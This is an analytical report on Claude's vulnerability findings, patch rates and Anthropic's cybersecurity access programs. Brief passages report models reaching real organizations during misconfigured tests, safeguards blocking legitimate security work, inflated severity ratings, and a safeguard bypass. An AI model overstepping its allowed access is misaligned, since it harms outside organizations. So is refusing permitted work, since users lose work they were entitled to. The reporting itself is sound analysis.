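A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude has found but nobody has checked. Some candidates go to the outside security firms for triage, and others go straight to maintainers, including those who asked for everything. Nearly two-thirds of the 5,087 reports went out without the firms' review, so the reports are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed findings.

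Patches amount to about 12% of reports but less than 2% of candidates, because 87% of the candidates had not reached a maintainer. The 12% is the better guide to what happens once a maintainer receives a report. The smaller figure reflects how little of Claude's total output has led to a repair so far, though an unknown number of the candidates are mistakes or duplicates that need no repair.

Some reports were also too recent for a patch to be likely, but that explains only part of the shortfall. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, or 6%. Even if all 629 patches in the November count were for those 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have been unpatched after more than five months. The true share is probably higher, since some of the patches must be for flaws reported later. A few of the early reports may have turned out to be duplicates, or flaws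 that the maintainers had decided not to fix.

### What the 94.2% counts

Anthropic's 94.2% "true positive rate" is the share of reviewed findings that the outside firms judged to be real. A finding counts as real even if someone had already reported the same flaw or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. A maintainer might decline because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code or because the project never promised to protect against that kind of attack.

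This rate is a reasonable measure of whether Claude reports flaws that don't exist, but it poorly predicts how many useful reports a maintainer will get. Anthropic describes it as only one proxy for impact and considers the number of patches more reliable, though slower to show progress.

The rate also covers only the 17% of candidates that the firms have examined. The firms start with those that look most serious, so the sample is not random, and the rate for the rest could be higher or lower.

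The share of reviewed findings that were confirmed has risen since the summer, but better findings cannot account for the whole rise. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), the August 26 dashboard showed 5,008 reviewed findings and 4,576 confirmed ones, a rate of 91.4%. By November, the number reviewed had grown by 1,368 and the number confirmed by 1,433, which raised the rate to 94.2%. If the firms had confirmed all 1,368 newly reviewed findings and no earlier ones, the rate would have reached only 93.2%.

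Somebody must therefore have reversed some of the earlier rejections or dropped them from the count. There may be a good reason, such as a second look at doubtful cases, but Anthropic's notes on changes to the dashboard don't give one.

Those notes do explain another change. Anthropic found that many of the flaws it had reported duplicated its other findings, so it stopped counting them. In October, the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who wanted them, but the November dashboard shows 3,225. If the two figures cover the same reports, roughly a third of what those maintainers received was repeats or findings that Anthropic later withdrew. The true positive rate does not reflect this burden on maintainers, because a repeat report of a real flaw still describes a real flaw.

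### VulnCheck's count of 217 fixes

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, has made the best-known criticism of these figures. He works mainly from Anthropic's ledger, a public list that accompanies the dashboard. For each finding it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic posts a hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but it lets anyone check later whether Anthropic has changed them. This partly answers the security writer Bruce Schneier, who complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was withholding details and asking for trust.

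VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 7,349 entries in the November 2 ledger. Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed, while 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. The 217 fixes are 0.57% of all candidates. Poireault's Infosecurity Magazine report, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), put the share at less than 0.5%, which is slightly too low.

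The dashboard of the same date shows 629 patches, almost three times as many. Neither the dashboard nor its glossary explains the difference. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), which compared VulnCheck's numbers with Anthropic's, treats the 217 as part of the 629, which seems the most natural reading. If so, Anthropic knows of another 412 patches but has not changed the status of those entries in the ledger.

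The mismatch also dates back to at least June, when Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* reported 27 fixed entries in the ledger, although the dashboard announcement had mentioned 88 published advisories. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202 fixed entries, while the dashboard showed 421 patches.

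Anthropic already knew of 421 patches in early September, but eight weeks later it had marked only 217 entries as fixed. Its policy of waiting after a patch before publishing the details, so that users have time to install it, cannot account for this gap, because the wait was only 45 days when Garrity described it in June. Garrity suspected that Anthropic was using AI to help maintain the ledger without enough review. Slow record-keeping of some kind is a plausible cause, but only Anthropic can confirm it.

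VulnCheck's November analysis emphasizes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months and only 15 fixes. But by the dashboard's count, maintainers patched another 208 flaws in that time, so repairs had not stalled, though they were still falling far behind discoveries.

Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own. A finding that matches an outsider's earlier report is listed as "withdrawn" instead. The surge in duplicates therefore doesn't support Garrity's further inference that other people were finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic held on to them. EconoTimes adds that the August ledger used a different label, "merged", so the counts behind the apparent jump from two duplicates to 1,654 aren't comparable.

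His concern about delay is still reasonable. In September, he identified 18 flaws that projects had patched before Anthropic reported them. In those cases, the maintainers had to spend time checking reports that didn't help them.

VulnCheck also keeps its own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic. By November it had 442, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026, and attackers were known to have used two of them. Garrity presents this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the low number of exploited flaws could equally be a sign of success, since defenders try to find flaws before anyone exploits them. The low share of CVEs is more informative, though it leaves out flaws that maintainers fixed without requesting an identifier.

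KIberblick points out that VulnCheck ended its analysis with an advertisement for its own products, which may explain the sharp tone. The individual counts do match Anthropic's records. KIberblick has an interest too, since it runs a smaller AI service that looks for flaws in open-source projects.

### How serious the flaws are

Garrity's September analysis compared Claude's severity ratings with maintainers' ratings for the findings that had both. Claude rated 91.5% of these findings critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

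The outside firms agree with Claude much more closely. On the November dashboard, Claude and the firms gave the same rating to 88% of 1,868 findings and were at most one level apart on 97.9%. Claude rated about 77% of these findings critical or high, and the firms about 76%. They disagreed most about which flaws were critical. The firms agreed on only 170 of the 302 that Claude rated critical, and lowered most of the others to high. They raised only 38 findings from low or medium to high or critical.

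Anthropic says that projects often have their own severity rules, which Claude cannot see when it rates a flaw, and that the firms' ratings tend to be lower because the firms take those rules into account. But the firms' ratings are barely lower than Claude's overall, so the firms probably judge a flaw more as Claude does than as a maintainer would. The comparisons with the firms and with maintainers also use different findings, because a maintainer's rating usually comes from a published advisory, and most of the flaws don't have one yet.

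Maintainers are not neutral either, since a critical flaw in their project is embarrassing and means urgent work, but they know how people use the software. Claude's rating is a starting point for deciding what to fix first, and someone who knows the program should check it.

### curl's experience

The most detailed account from a maintainer is about curl, a free tool and code library that phones, cars and televisions use to transfer data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, has published his team's verdicts on two sets of Claude's findings.

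The earlier set came from Mythos Preview in May. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to the model, but the access was delayed, and someone else ran the scan for him. The resulting report, which he describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After some hours of work, his team accepted one, with low severity. Three others were behavior that curl's documentation already covered, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs that were not classed as vulnerabilities, and hardly any were false alarms.

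Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mainly marketing. He saw no sign that it found more advanced flaws than other AI tools, which had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. He acknowledged that those fixes had removed many of the easier bugs before Mythos scanned the code. One scan of unusually well-tested code is weak evidence of what the model would find in a neglected library.

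In the autumn, Anthropic reported a much more serious flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that curl would release its next version early because of a high-severity vulnerability. The project had published only two others of that severity since 2021. The fix was due on October 14, along with fixes for 21 less severe flaws. Stenberg joined OSS Scanner because of this discovery, according to his weekly email of November 14, 2026.

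The scanner's first email arrived on November 5 with 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one of them medium and the other 44 low. VulnCheck's analysis four days later covered 34 of the reports. curl had decided that 19 of these were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. It had not yet decided on the other nine.

By November 18, the team had reached a verdict on all 45, which Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, sets out:

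| curl's verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The fix suggested in the completely wrong report would have replaced safe code with code that had the vulnerability the report described.

These verdicts largely explain the dispute over accuracy. Claude identified a real problem in 41 of the 45 reports, or 91%, which is close to Anthropic's forecast for the scanner, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standard. Many of the 36 ordinary bugs might count as true positives on Anthropic's dashboard, since the firms also accept real bugs that fall outside a project's threat model. The 94.2% rate and a maintainer's judgment that most reports aren't vulnerabilities can therefore both be correct.

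The figure is only 11% partly because curl's team had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities and now classes more far-fetched cases as bugs. Even so, Stenberg wrote that the confirmed share was below curl's average for 2026, and that ordinary bugs normally make up about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl receives. He considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. Most of the reports wolfSSL received were also valid, but few led to CVEs.

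The scanner's pilot test covered only critical and high-severity findings, so curl's results add some evidence about less serious ones. They suggest that these are mostly real but often not worth treating as security problems. Many of those in curl were faults that no user had ever run into.

The people who had to sort them were already struggling. In May, Stenberg wrote that security reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, and that his wife had for the first time voiced concern about his hours. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) announced that from October 26 people would have to submit low- and medium-severity reports publicly, so that outsiders could help. He blamed an "avalanche" of reports from many sources, not only Anthropic. curl then publicly posted all 45 of the scanner's findings, although the scanner's terms normally require secrecy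 until a fix is ready.

Even so, only eleven of the reported bugs were still open on November 18, so the curl team had dealt with about 30 of the 41 real problems in less than two weeks. A few of Claude's suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to read an overlong report and write the fix. Stenberg said curl might reconsider its participation if the findings remained so trivial.

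### Whether human review is the bottleneck

Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic to comment on VulnCheck's November analysis but had received no answer when it published its article. Anthropic had already given its general explanation on its dashboard, where it describes human triage as "the rate limiting step" and notes that patches take a long time to create.

The numbers support this for the early stages. Between the August and November dashboards, the number of reviewed findings grew by about 20 a day, while Claude added about 174 candidates a day. At that rate of review, the firms would need more than four years to review the remaining 31,590 candidates, even if Claude found nothing new.

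Human review cannot explain why maintainers had received 4,458 reports for which Anthropic knew of no patch. Hiring more reviewers would mostly add to that number. In May, Anthropic had counted patching as part of the bottleneck too, which fits the evidence better. OSS Scanner speeds up reporting, so it could easily increase the number of reported flaws without a patch unless its reproducers and suggested patches also save maintainers a lot of time.

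KIberblick argues that checking reports carefully before sending them leads to more repairs. Its own service had checked and reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, which had fixed 80% of them. That is an average of eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports alone does not explain the difference in repair rates. But 15 projects is a small sample, and KIberblick may have chosen ones that respond quickly. The number of reports Anthropic sends also varies widely between projects. For example, curl received 45 in one email.

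### What the figures can predict for industrial systems

The dashboard covers only open-source software. If Hitachi or Rockwell finds a flaw in its own code with Claude and fixes it, the fix does not appear on the dashboard. The 12% is therefore not a forecast for the Critical Infrastructure Defense Program.

An equipment maker might do much better. It has paid engineers, it knows its own threat model, and its customers can complain if it ignores a serious flaw. The curl maintainers' quick work in November suggests that a capable team can fix most of the bugs reported to it, at least when they are small. But an equipment maker may also have to test each change on several generations of hardware.

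The dashboard counts fixes once they are released, whether or not they have been installed, so an industrial program could report a higher share of flaws patched and still leave more machines exposed.

The disagreement over severity probably carries over to plants. Claude rated flaws without knowing each project's rules, and it would know even less about a particular plant unless someone described the pumps, the safety limits and the network. When a rating is exaggerated, curl's maintainers lose some hours to reading, but a plant could shut down unnecessarily or use up an outage that the staff needed to fix a more dangerous flaw.

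Fixes to open-source software can also reach industrial equipment, though the dashboard doesn't show how often they do. The flaw Claude found in open62541, the library for communication between industrial machines, could let a program write to the wrong place in memory. Anthropic lists this flaw under two CVE numbers, so counting CVE numbers would overstate the number of flaws.

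## Anthropic's other cybersecurity programs

Anthropic had produced most of the findings on its dashboard before it launched the Cyber Mission. In the six months before the launch, it gave selected defenders access to its strongest models, offered credits for using them, and started selling a scanner for companies' own code. These programs continue alongside the Mission, and their rules probably apply to some of its partners.

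### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, with 11 other organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released this model to the public because it judged the model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Members could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, examine compiled programs, and rehearse attacks on their own systems.

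The purpose was to give these organizations a head start on attackers. In June, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If that forecast is right, the head start will end between December 2026 and June 2027, which leaves little time for a plant that shuts down once a year.

About 150 organizations from more than 15 countries joined Project Glasswing in June, many of them from industries that the first group had mostly lacked, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders can't tell how many of them operate water or power systems. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites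 a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access.

New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Selecting members by the potential reach of an attack is a sensible way to ration a dangerous tool, but it would exclude any town water utility. Such a utility might still benefit indirectly, because many of the new members were vendors whose code other organizations use.

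Anthropic also wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had about 200 members. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued a week later that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders get the best capabilities. A security firm with Mythos could offer customers a kind of scan that an equally skilled rival without it could not.

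### The suspension of Mythos 5 in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. It released Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to the public, and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the directive came from the Commerce Department, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

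Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify some software flaws. Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also tested several less capable models, including one from OpenAI, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Anthropic considered the finding minor, but it is a party to the dispute, so its view should be treated with some caution. It still trained a new safety classifier, an automated system that blocks risky requests, and accepted that the classifier would also block harmless coding work more often.

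The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic announced on July 1 that it had restored access to both models. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Members outside the United States may have waited longer for Mythos 5, since Anthropic was still discussing their access with the government on June 30. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) noted in August that arranging Europe's access had taken a standoff.

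The interruption probably did little harm to repair work. Glasswing's partners had used Mythos 5 for only three days, and the order left Anthropic's other models available, presumably including Mythos Preview. A similar order would do more harm if it suspended a model that a firm relied on to check a patch during a plant's only shutdown of the year.

Anthropic responded by working more closely with the government. It promised to give officials early access to new models and their safeguards, and to tell them about significant ways around those safeguards. It also asked for regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a "durable, transparent process" that would make access to models more predictable for defenders.

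### Results without direct access in August

By August, Anthropic had found a way to spread the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving many more people access to it. The company began working with security vendors to run the model in the background of their products. Anthropic reasoned that the risk is greatest when users can talk to a model directly and steer it toward an attack. Users who receive only a security alert or a suggested patch have much less opportunity to do so.

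A utility that already buys a monitoring product could get help from Mythos 5 this way without applying for anything. But its engineer couldn't ask the model a follow-up question, such as whether a proposed patch would lock out the backup server, unless the vendor had built that question into the product.

TNW linked this caution to an incident Anthropic disclosed in July, in which three of its models reached real organizations during misconfigured security tests. The incident is a reason to limit what a model can connect to, as well as who can prompt it.

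### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic had also run the first version of the Cyber Verification Program (CVP) since the spring. It was a free, application-based scheme, Anthropic wrote, for professionals whose legitimate work the safeguards kept interrupting. It covered the company's Opus and Sonnet models, but not Mythos. The expanded program of October 6 combined it with Glasswing and added Mythos to every level of access. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) describes three tiers, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page for applicants, gives the details:

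| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | Responding to incidents, studying malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorized attack tests, including writing exploits | Authorized attack tests of systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
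| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Every tier forbids physical damage, mass destruction of data and extortion. A team testing a power grid could presumably use Claude to show that an intruder's command would reach a controller, but not to break the equipment the controller operates.

Anthropic thinks most infrastructure operators belong in the Defense tier, and running a power plant does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that operators of any size, including municipal utilities, can apply for Defense Access. This is an improvement for small utilities, which had no realistic chance of joining Glasswing. Their engineers can now apply with an ordinary paid subscription and should get an answer within days.

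Anthropic tested whether the tiers differ on a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Todd reports that the public model's safeguards stopped every attempt at the first prompt, while the Defense tier's stopped 46 of 50. The Red Team tier blocked nothing, and the model completed 34 of the 50 attacks, the same number as without safeguards. Protection against this kind of misuse in the Red Team tier therefore depends mostly on choosing the right applicants and monitoring what they do.

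### How Anthropic vets applicants

To apply for the Defense tier, individuals show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organizations supply their legal name, address and registration number. Both describe the security work they do. Organizations must also declare that their staff log in with a second proof of identity and that they replace their API keys, the passwords their software uses to reach Claude, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept API keys for this tier and will require a phishing-resistant login method. A utility with one part-time technician may find this change harder than applying.

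Red Team applicants also have to run background checks, use devices that the organization controls, and limit which outside addresses those devices can reach. They need evidence that attack testing is their job. A testing firm can provide a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for a CVE. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, and can show an example of recent work. A utility's own team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

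To get Specialized Access, an organization has to prove that it is authorized to test critical systems and list the tasks it can't do in the Red Team tier. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Glasswing's members moved into this tier and did not need new approval for current models.

The government's role could matter to companies outside the United States. For example, a European grid operator that wants the fewest restrictions must pass a review in which U.S. officials take part. Anthropic sets no target date for a decision. An early October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company also considers an applicant's legal environment, including the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over its access. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

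Much of the vetting relies on applicants' own statements about their security, which are weaker evidence than an inspection. Anthropic can compensate by monitoring how approved users behave. It requires everyone in the program to let it keep their data for this purpose, except organizations with an existing exemption. Anthropic plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control, but has not yet made that option generally available.

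The rules on outside work are the most relevant to the CIDP. A tier normally covers only an organization's own code, products and infrastructure. A security firm that wants to scan a utility's systems needs separate approval for that service, and the utility may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. At first, Anthropic accepted such applications only for services like this one. It later began accepting them for some defensive products that customers use themselves, provided the customers can't direct the model or see its raw output.

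Neither Anthropic nor Sabin explains whether these rules apply to the CIDP's partners or whether Anthropic made separate arrangements with them. If the rules apply, Dragos would need one approval to study its own software with Claude and another to study a customer's.

### Credits and cash

Approval for a tier does not pay for using the model. On the cheapest individual plan, for example, Mythos is available only with usage credits. Anthropic has given away large amounts of these credits through several programs, along with much smaller amounts of money:

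| Recipient or program | Usage credits | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| Python Software Foundation (January 2026) | – | $1.5 million over two years |
| Project Glasswing (April) | Up to $100 million | $4 million |
| State, local, tribal and territorial governments (June) | Up to $15 million | None reported |
| Defender Advantage Fund (August) | $35 million | None reported |

The credits total up to $150 million, about 27 times the $5.5 million in cash. The two amounts are hard to compare because recipients can spend credits only on Claude. Anthropic also values credits at the price it charges customers, so a dollar of credits probably costs the company less than a dollar.

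Credits can still be worth a lot to an organization with skilled staff, though the saving would matter little to a company like Microsoft. Anthropic has not published how it divided the $100 million, but an even split among about 200 Glasswing members would give each $500,000. That would be enough for six or seven thorough scans of a large control system at $75,000 each.

Cash can pay for the people and equipment that credits can't. Of the $4 million, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF. The other $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many widely used open-source projects and planned to spend the money on infrastructure such as its build systems and security processes. The Python grant came before Glasswing. Willison (2026) quotes the Python Software Foundation's statement that the grant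 would support its general work as well as security work on the Python language and its package index, from which programmers download shared Python code.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that the Defender Advantage Fund would start with a few larger grants to organizations that help maintainers. TNW objected that "credits are not maintainers" and that the fund helps projects that already have people to do the work.

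Since September 11, European rules have required the organizations that look after open-source projects to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Claude can draft these reports, but a person has to find out what happened and answer the regulator's questions.

StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that US states and towns were trying to make up for canceled federal support, including a cybersecurity grant program and a center that shared security information among the states. Anthropic offered them credits, training, and written procedures for common security tasks. According to the company, one state's security team found more than 40 vulnerabilities in its systems within hours. The company's account does not include how many of them the state then fixed, which would be a better measure of the help.

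California and Texas joined the program at the start, and Constantin reported that by October Anthropic had given models and support to more than half of the states. The program began with public models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and remained separate from Glasswing, so members did not automatically get access to Mythos. Since October, state security teams have been able to apply for Mythos access through the CVP.

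### Claude Security

Anthropic also sells Claude Security, a scanner for code that the customer owns. The customer selects a repository, and Claude traces how data moves between files and which inputs the program trusts. This lets it look for faults in the program's logic, such as a function that anyone can use without a password. Older scanners, which mostly compare code with prewritten patterns, often miss such faults.

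According to Anthropic's *Claude Security*, Claude then re-examines each finding and tries to prove or disprove it. The customer receives a ranked list of findings, each with a severity rating, a confidence rating, and a suggested patch. A person has to approve a patch before it goes into the program. Customers can also schedule regular scans and send new findings to the tools their engineers already use.

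The service first used Anthropic's public models and switched to Mythos 5 in August, while the service was in public beta for large business customers. Anthropic charges by the amount of text the model processes, with no separate fee. Customers receive Mythos 5's findings but can't use the model directly. If they work on a fix in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, it runs on whichever models they already have.

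Claude Security suits an equipment maker better than a power plant. Rockwell could scan the software for a new controller every week and fix many faults before shipping it, when fixing them costs least. A plant rarely has the source code of the controllers it bought, so it can scan little besides programs its own engineers wrote. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview for similar checks before releasing software. Such checks may do more good in the long run than searching old products, because plants don't have to stop a pump to install fixes that a product already includes.

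### Security experts on the October expansion

The security executives Todd interviewed responded cautiously to the expanded CVP. Reuters had reported that Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, a total drawn from a survey of some of them. Todd pointed out that fewer than half of those surveyed disclosed how many they had patched. He concluded that repair remained the bottleneck, and that Anthropic's announcement did not fully explain what happens after the AI finds a bug.

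The executives disagree slightly about what is hardest. Ram Varadarajan, the head of the security company Acalvio, said that finding vulnerabilities "was never the real bottleneck". He thinks the hard part is knowing which ones matter and stopping those. He wants faster discovery combined with changes to how companies build their networks, an approach that would suit plants that can't patch.

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer of Noma Security, argued that a company shouldn't need to suffer an attack before it fixes a flaw. She also said that a large number of CVEs doesn't prove a program's value, because a flaw in an exposed critical system is very different from the same flaw behind effective isolation. Aviv Nahum of Above Security added that attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from. A model can't assess either factor without information about the network around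 the code.

All three work for companies that sell security products, and an emphasis on what happens after a flaw is discovered suits those companies. But Anthropic had already reached much the same conclusion in June, when it said it would steadily shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patched software into use. The wider access of October 6 helps mostly with finding and confirming flaws, although approved users can also have Claude write patches.

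### What the Cyber Mission adds

The CIDP's clearest addition is its on-site engineers. Anthropic's technical staff already gave state and local governments weekly training, and the company offered trusted security teams the tools it had built for Glasswing. An engineer who works beside a partner's staff can do more, such as discover that a scan keeps failing because half of a controller's code is in a format the model handles badly. But engineers are much harder to supply in large numbers than credits, so the CIDP can't grow as quickly as the CVP.

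The CIDP also differs from the earlier programs in its focus on operational technology. Glasswing admitted power and water companies in June, but it selected members by how much damage an attack on their code could do. The CVP sorts applicants by the kind of security work they perform. Neither was designed for installing fixes on machines that have to keep running. The CIDP at least includes companies whose business includes this work.

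OSS Scanner provides free reports that no person has reviewed. Claude Security customers also receive findings that only Claude has checked, but they pay for them and usually have engineers to sort them. A utility is better protected from mistakes if its security firm works under the CVP's rules for outside services, because the firm's staff must review the results before the utility sees them.

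## How the announcement was received

News coverage of the Cyber Mission was brief, and much of it summarized Anthropic's blog post. Reporters asked good questions about cost, testing and unreviewed bug reports, but few people outside Anthropic and its partners seem to have commented publicly.

### Press coverage

Anthropic gave the news first to Axios, where Sabin presented it as a change of approach, with the company sending engineers as well as providing access to its models. Sabin also raised the questions of who pays and how partners test fixes. Johnson at CyberScoop put the phrase "long-term commitment" in the headline and took every quotation from Anthropic's post.

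The next day, two outlets focused on the scanner's unreviewed bug reports, the feature most likely to create work for others. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*, led with the reports and then mentioned the 11 industrial partners. In The Next Web, Constantin noted the lack of human review directly under the headline, alongside the $1,000 cap on Anthropic's liability.

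Sabin's two questions were the main independent contribution to the coverage of the CIDP, and Constantin credited Axios with both. Neither Sabin nor Johnson quoted an operator or an outside expert. The scanner got closer scrutiny than the CIDP, even though the CIDP could affect a town's water supply. Pogorelec reported the results of the scanner's pilot test, and KIberblick read its terms of use, counted the enrolled projects and criticized the lack of a deadline. One likely reason is that the scanner's web page, repository and terms are public, while Anthropic's agreements with its industrial partners are private.

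Other outlets mostly relayed the news. International Business Times' *AI Will Make Cyberattacks More Dangerous* (2026) attributed its description of the program to Axios. In Brazil, Jornal 24 Horas' *Cyber Mission* (2026) repeated Anthropic's statement that advanced tools had not yet reached enough of the defenders who need them.

Sina Finance's *Anthropic推出范围更广的网络安全防御计划* (2026), a short Chinese report, described the engineers and threat research as going to infrastructure operators, but under the CIDP they go to the partners.

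### Support and criticism

A limited search found no public reaction to the launch from infrastructure operators, government agencies, unions, consumer groups or investors, or from industrial security practitioners outside the partner companies. This silence is hard to interpret and isn't evidence of approval. Utilities rarely discuss their security suppliers, and a union or consumer group would have had little to respond to, since Anthropic named no plants, prices or effects on jobs.

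Most of the support on record comes from organizations with a stake in the program, such as Hitachi and Nozomi Networks, which made statements about joining. The operational technology industry had complained in the spring about being left out of the first access to Mythos Preview, so at least some of its companies already wanted what Anthropic later offered. Several open-source maintainers also praised Claude's reports, though others objected to exaggerated severity ratings.

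The most relevant criticism predates the Mission by six months. In April, David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that his field had "never had a problem finding vulnerabilities". He said companies find them every day and "have a pile of them that we just don't fix". He pointed out that, by Anthropic's account, more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found by then were still unpatched.

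Lindner's criticism of the model was partly unfair, because Anthropic had only just found many of those flaws and nobody could have patched them all by then. But his description of the backlog of unpatched flaws fits a power plant well, and Anthropic had accepted much of his argument by October.

IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026) summarizes how security practitioners on the research firm's faculty responded to the industry's August warning letter. They thought the challenge was to turn AI capabilities into "operational readiness", and recommended training more people, forming partnerships between companies and public bodies, and improving security fundamentals. They were not commenting on the Cyber Mission, but their advice applies to it. On-site engineers can help train a partner's analysts, though they would do less for technicians who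 run the pumps.

### OpenAI's billion-dollar program

OpenAI announced a larger program five weeks before the Cyber Mission. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes $1 billion in support for organizations that protect essential services. Daybreak is the company's name for the cybersecurity models and products it offers to verified defenders.

| | Anthropic's Cyber Mission | Daybreak for Frontline Defenders |
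|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 8 | September 3 |
| Money | No total reported | $1 billion |
| Period | "Long-term" | Six months |
| Main recipients | Partner companies; open-source projects that enroll | Utilities, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers |
| Help from people | On-site engineers | Training and technical support |
| Commercial partners | 11 companies | More than 35 products and services |

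OpenAI's $1 billion is nearly seven times the $150 million in usage credits that Anthropic had offered through its earlier programs, but the two companies may not be counting the same thing. OpenAI includes training, technical support and partnerships in the total in one place, but describes the whole amount as subsidized access in another. It also doesn't say whether the figure is the full price of the usage or only the discount.

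OpenAI wants recipients to use up the money within six months, or about $5.5 million a day. Outsiders can check its progress against that amount and deadline, but the target measures only spending. OpenAI could meet it by having large organizations run long scans, even if few of them repaired anything.

For a small utility, the biggest difference is that it can approach OpenAI directly. OpenAI gives priority to water systems and grid operators with limited resources, starting in the United States. Such a utility can apply to Anthropic for access through the Cyber Verification Program, but that program doesn't pay for the model, and the CIDP has no equivalent route. However, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that submitting the form doesn't guarantee funding, access or a particular timeline.

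After the summer's attacks on water systems, OpenAI had also offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. It reported that teams reviewed code and configurations, developed patches and confirmed fixes while water service continued. The CIDP is meant to do similar work. But OpenAI didn't name any utilities or say how many repairs were made, so its account is no easier to check than Anthropic's statement that several partners were already fixing flaws.

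OpenAI is running a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) that combines model access with guided training. MS-ISAC provides threat information and incident support to thousands of public bodies. It already works with utilities and local governments and, unlike most of Anthropic's founding partners, isn't trying to sell them consulting or equipment.

OpenAI has also met utilities in person. It reported that participants at one meeting came from 40 states and the District of Columbia and together served more than half of the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that this figure measures "the utilities that came to a meeting". All of a company's customers would be counted if it sent one manager to San Francisco, even if it never used Daybreak.

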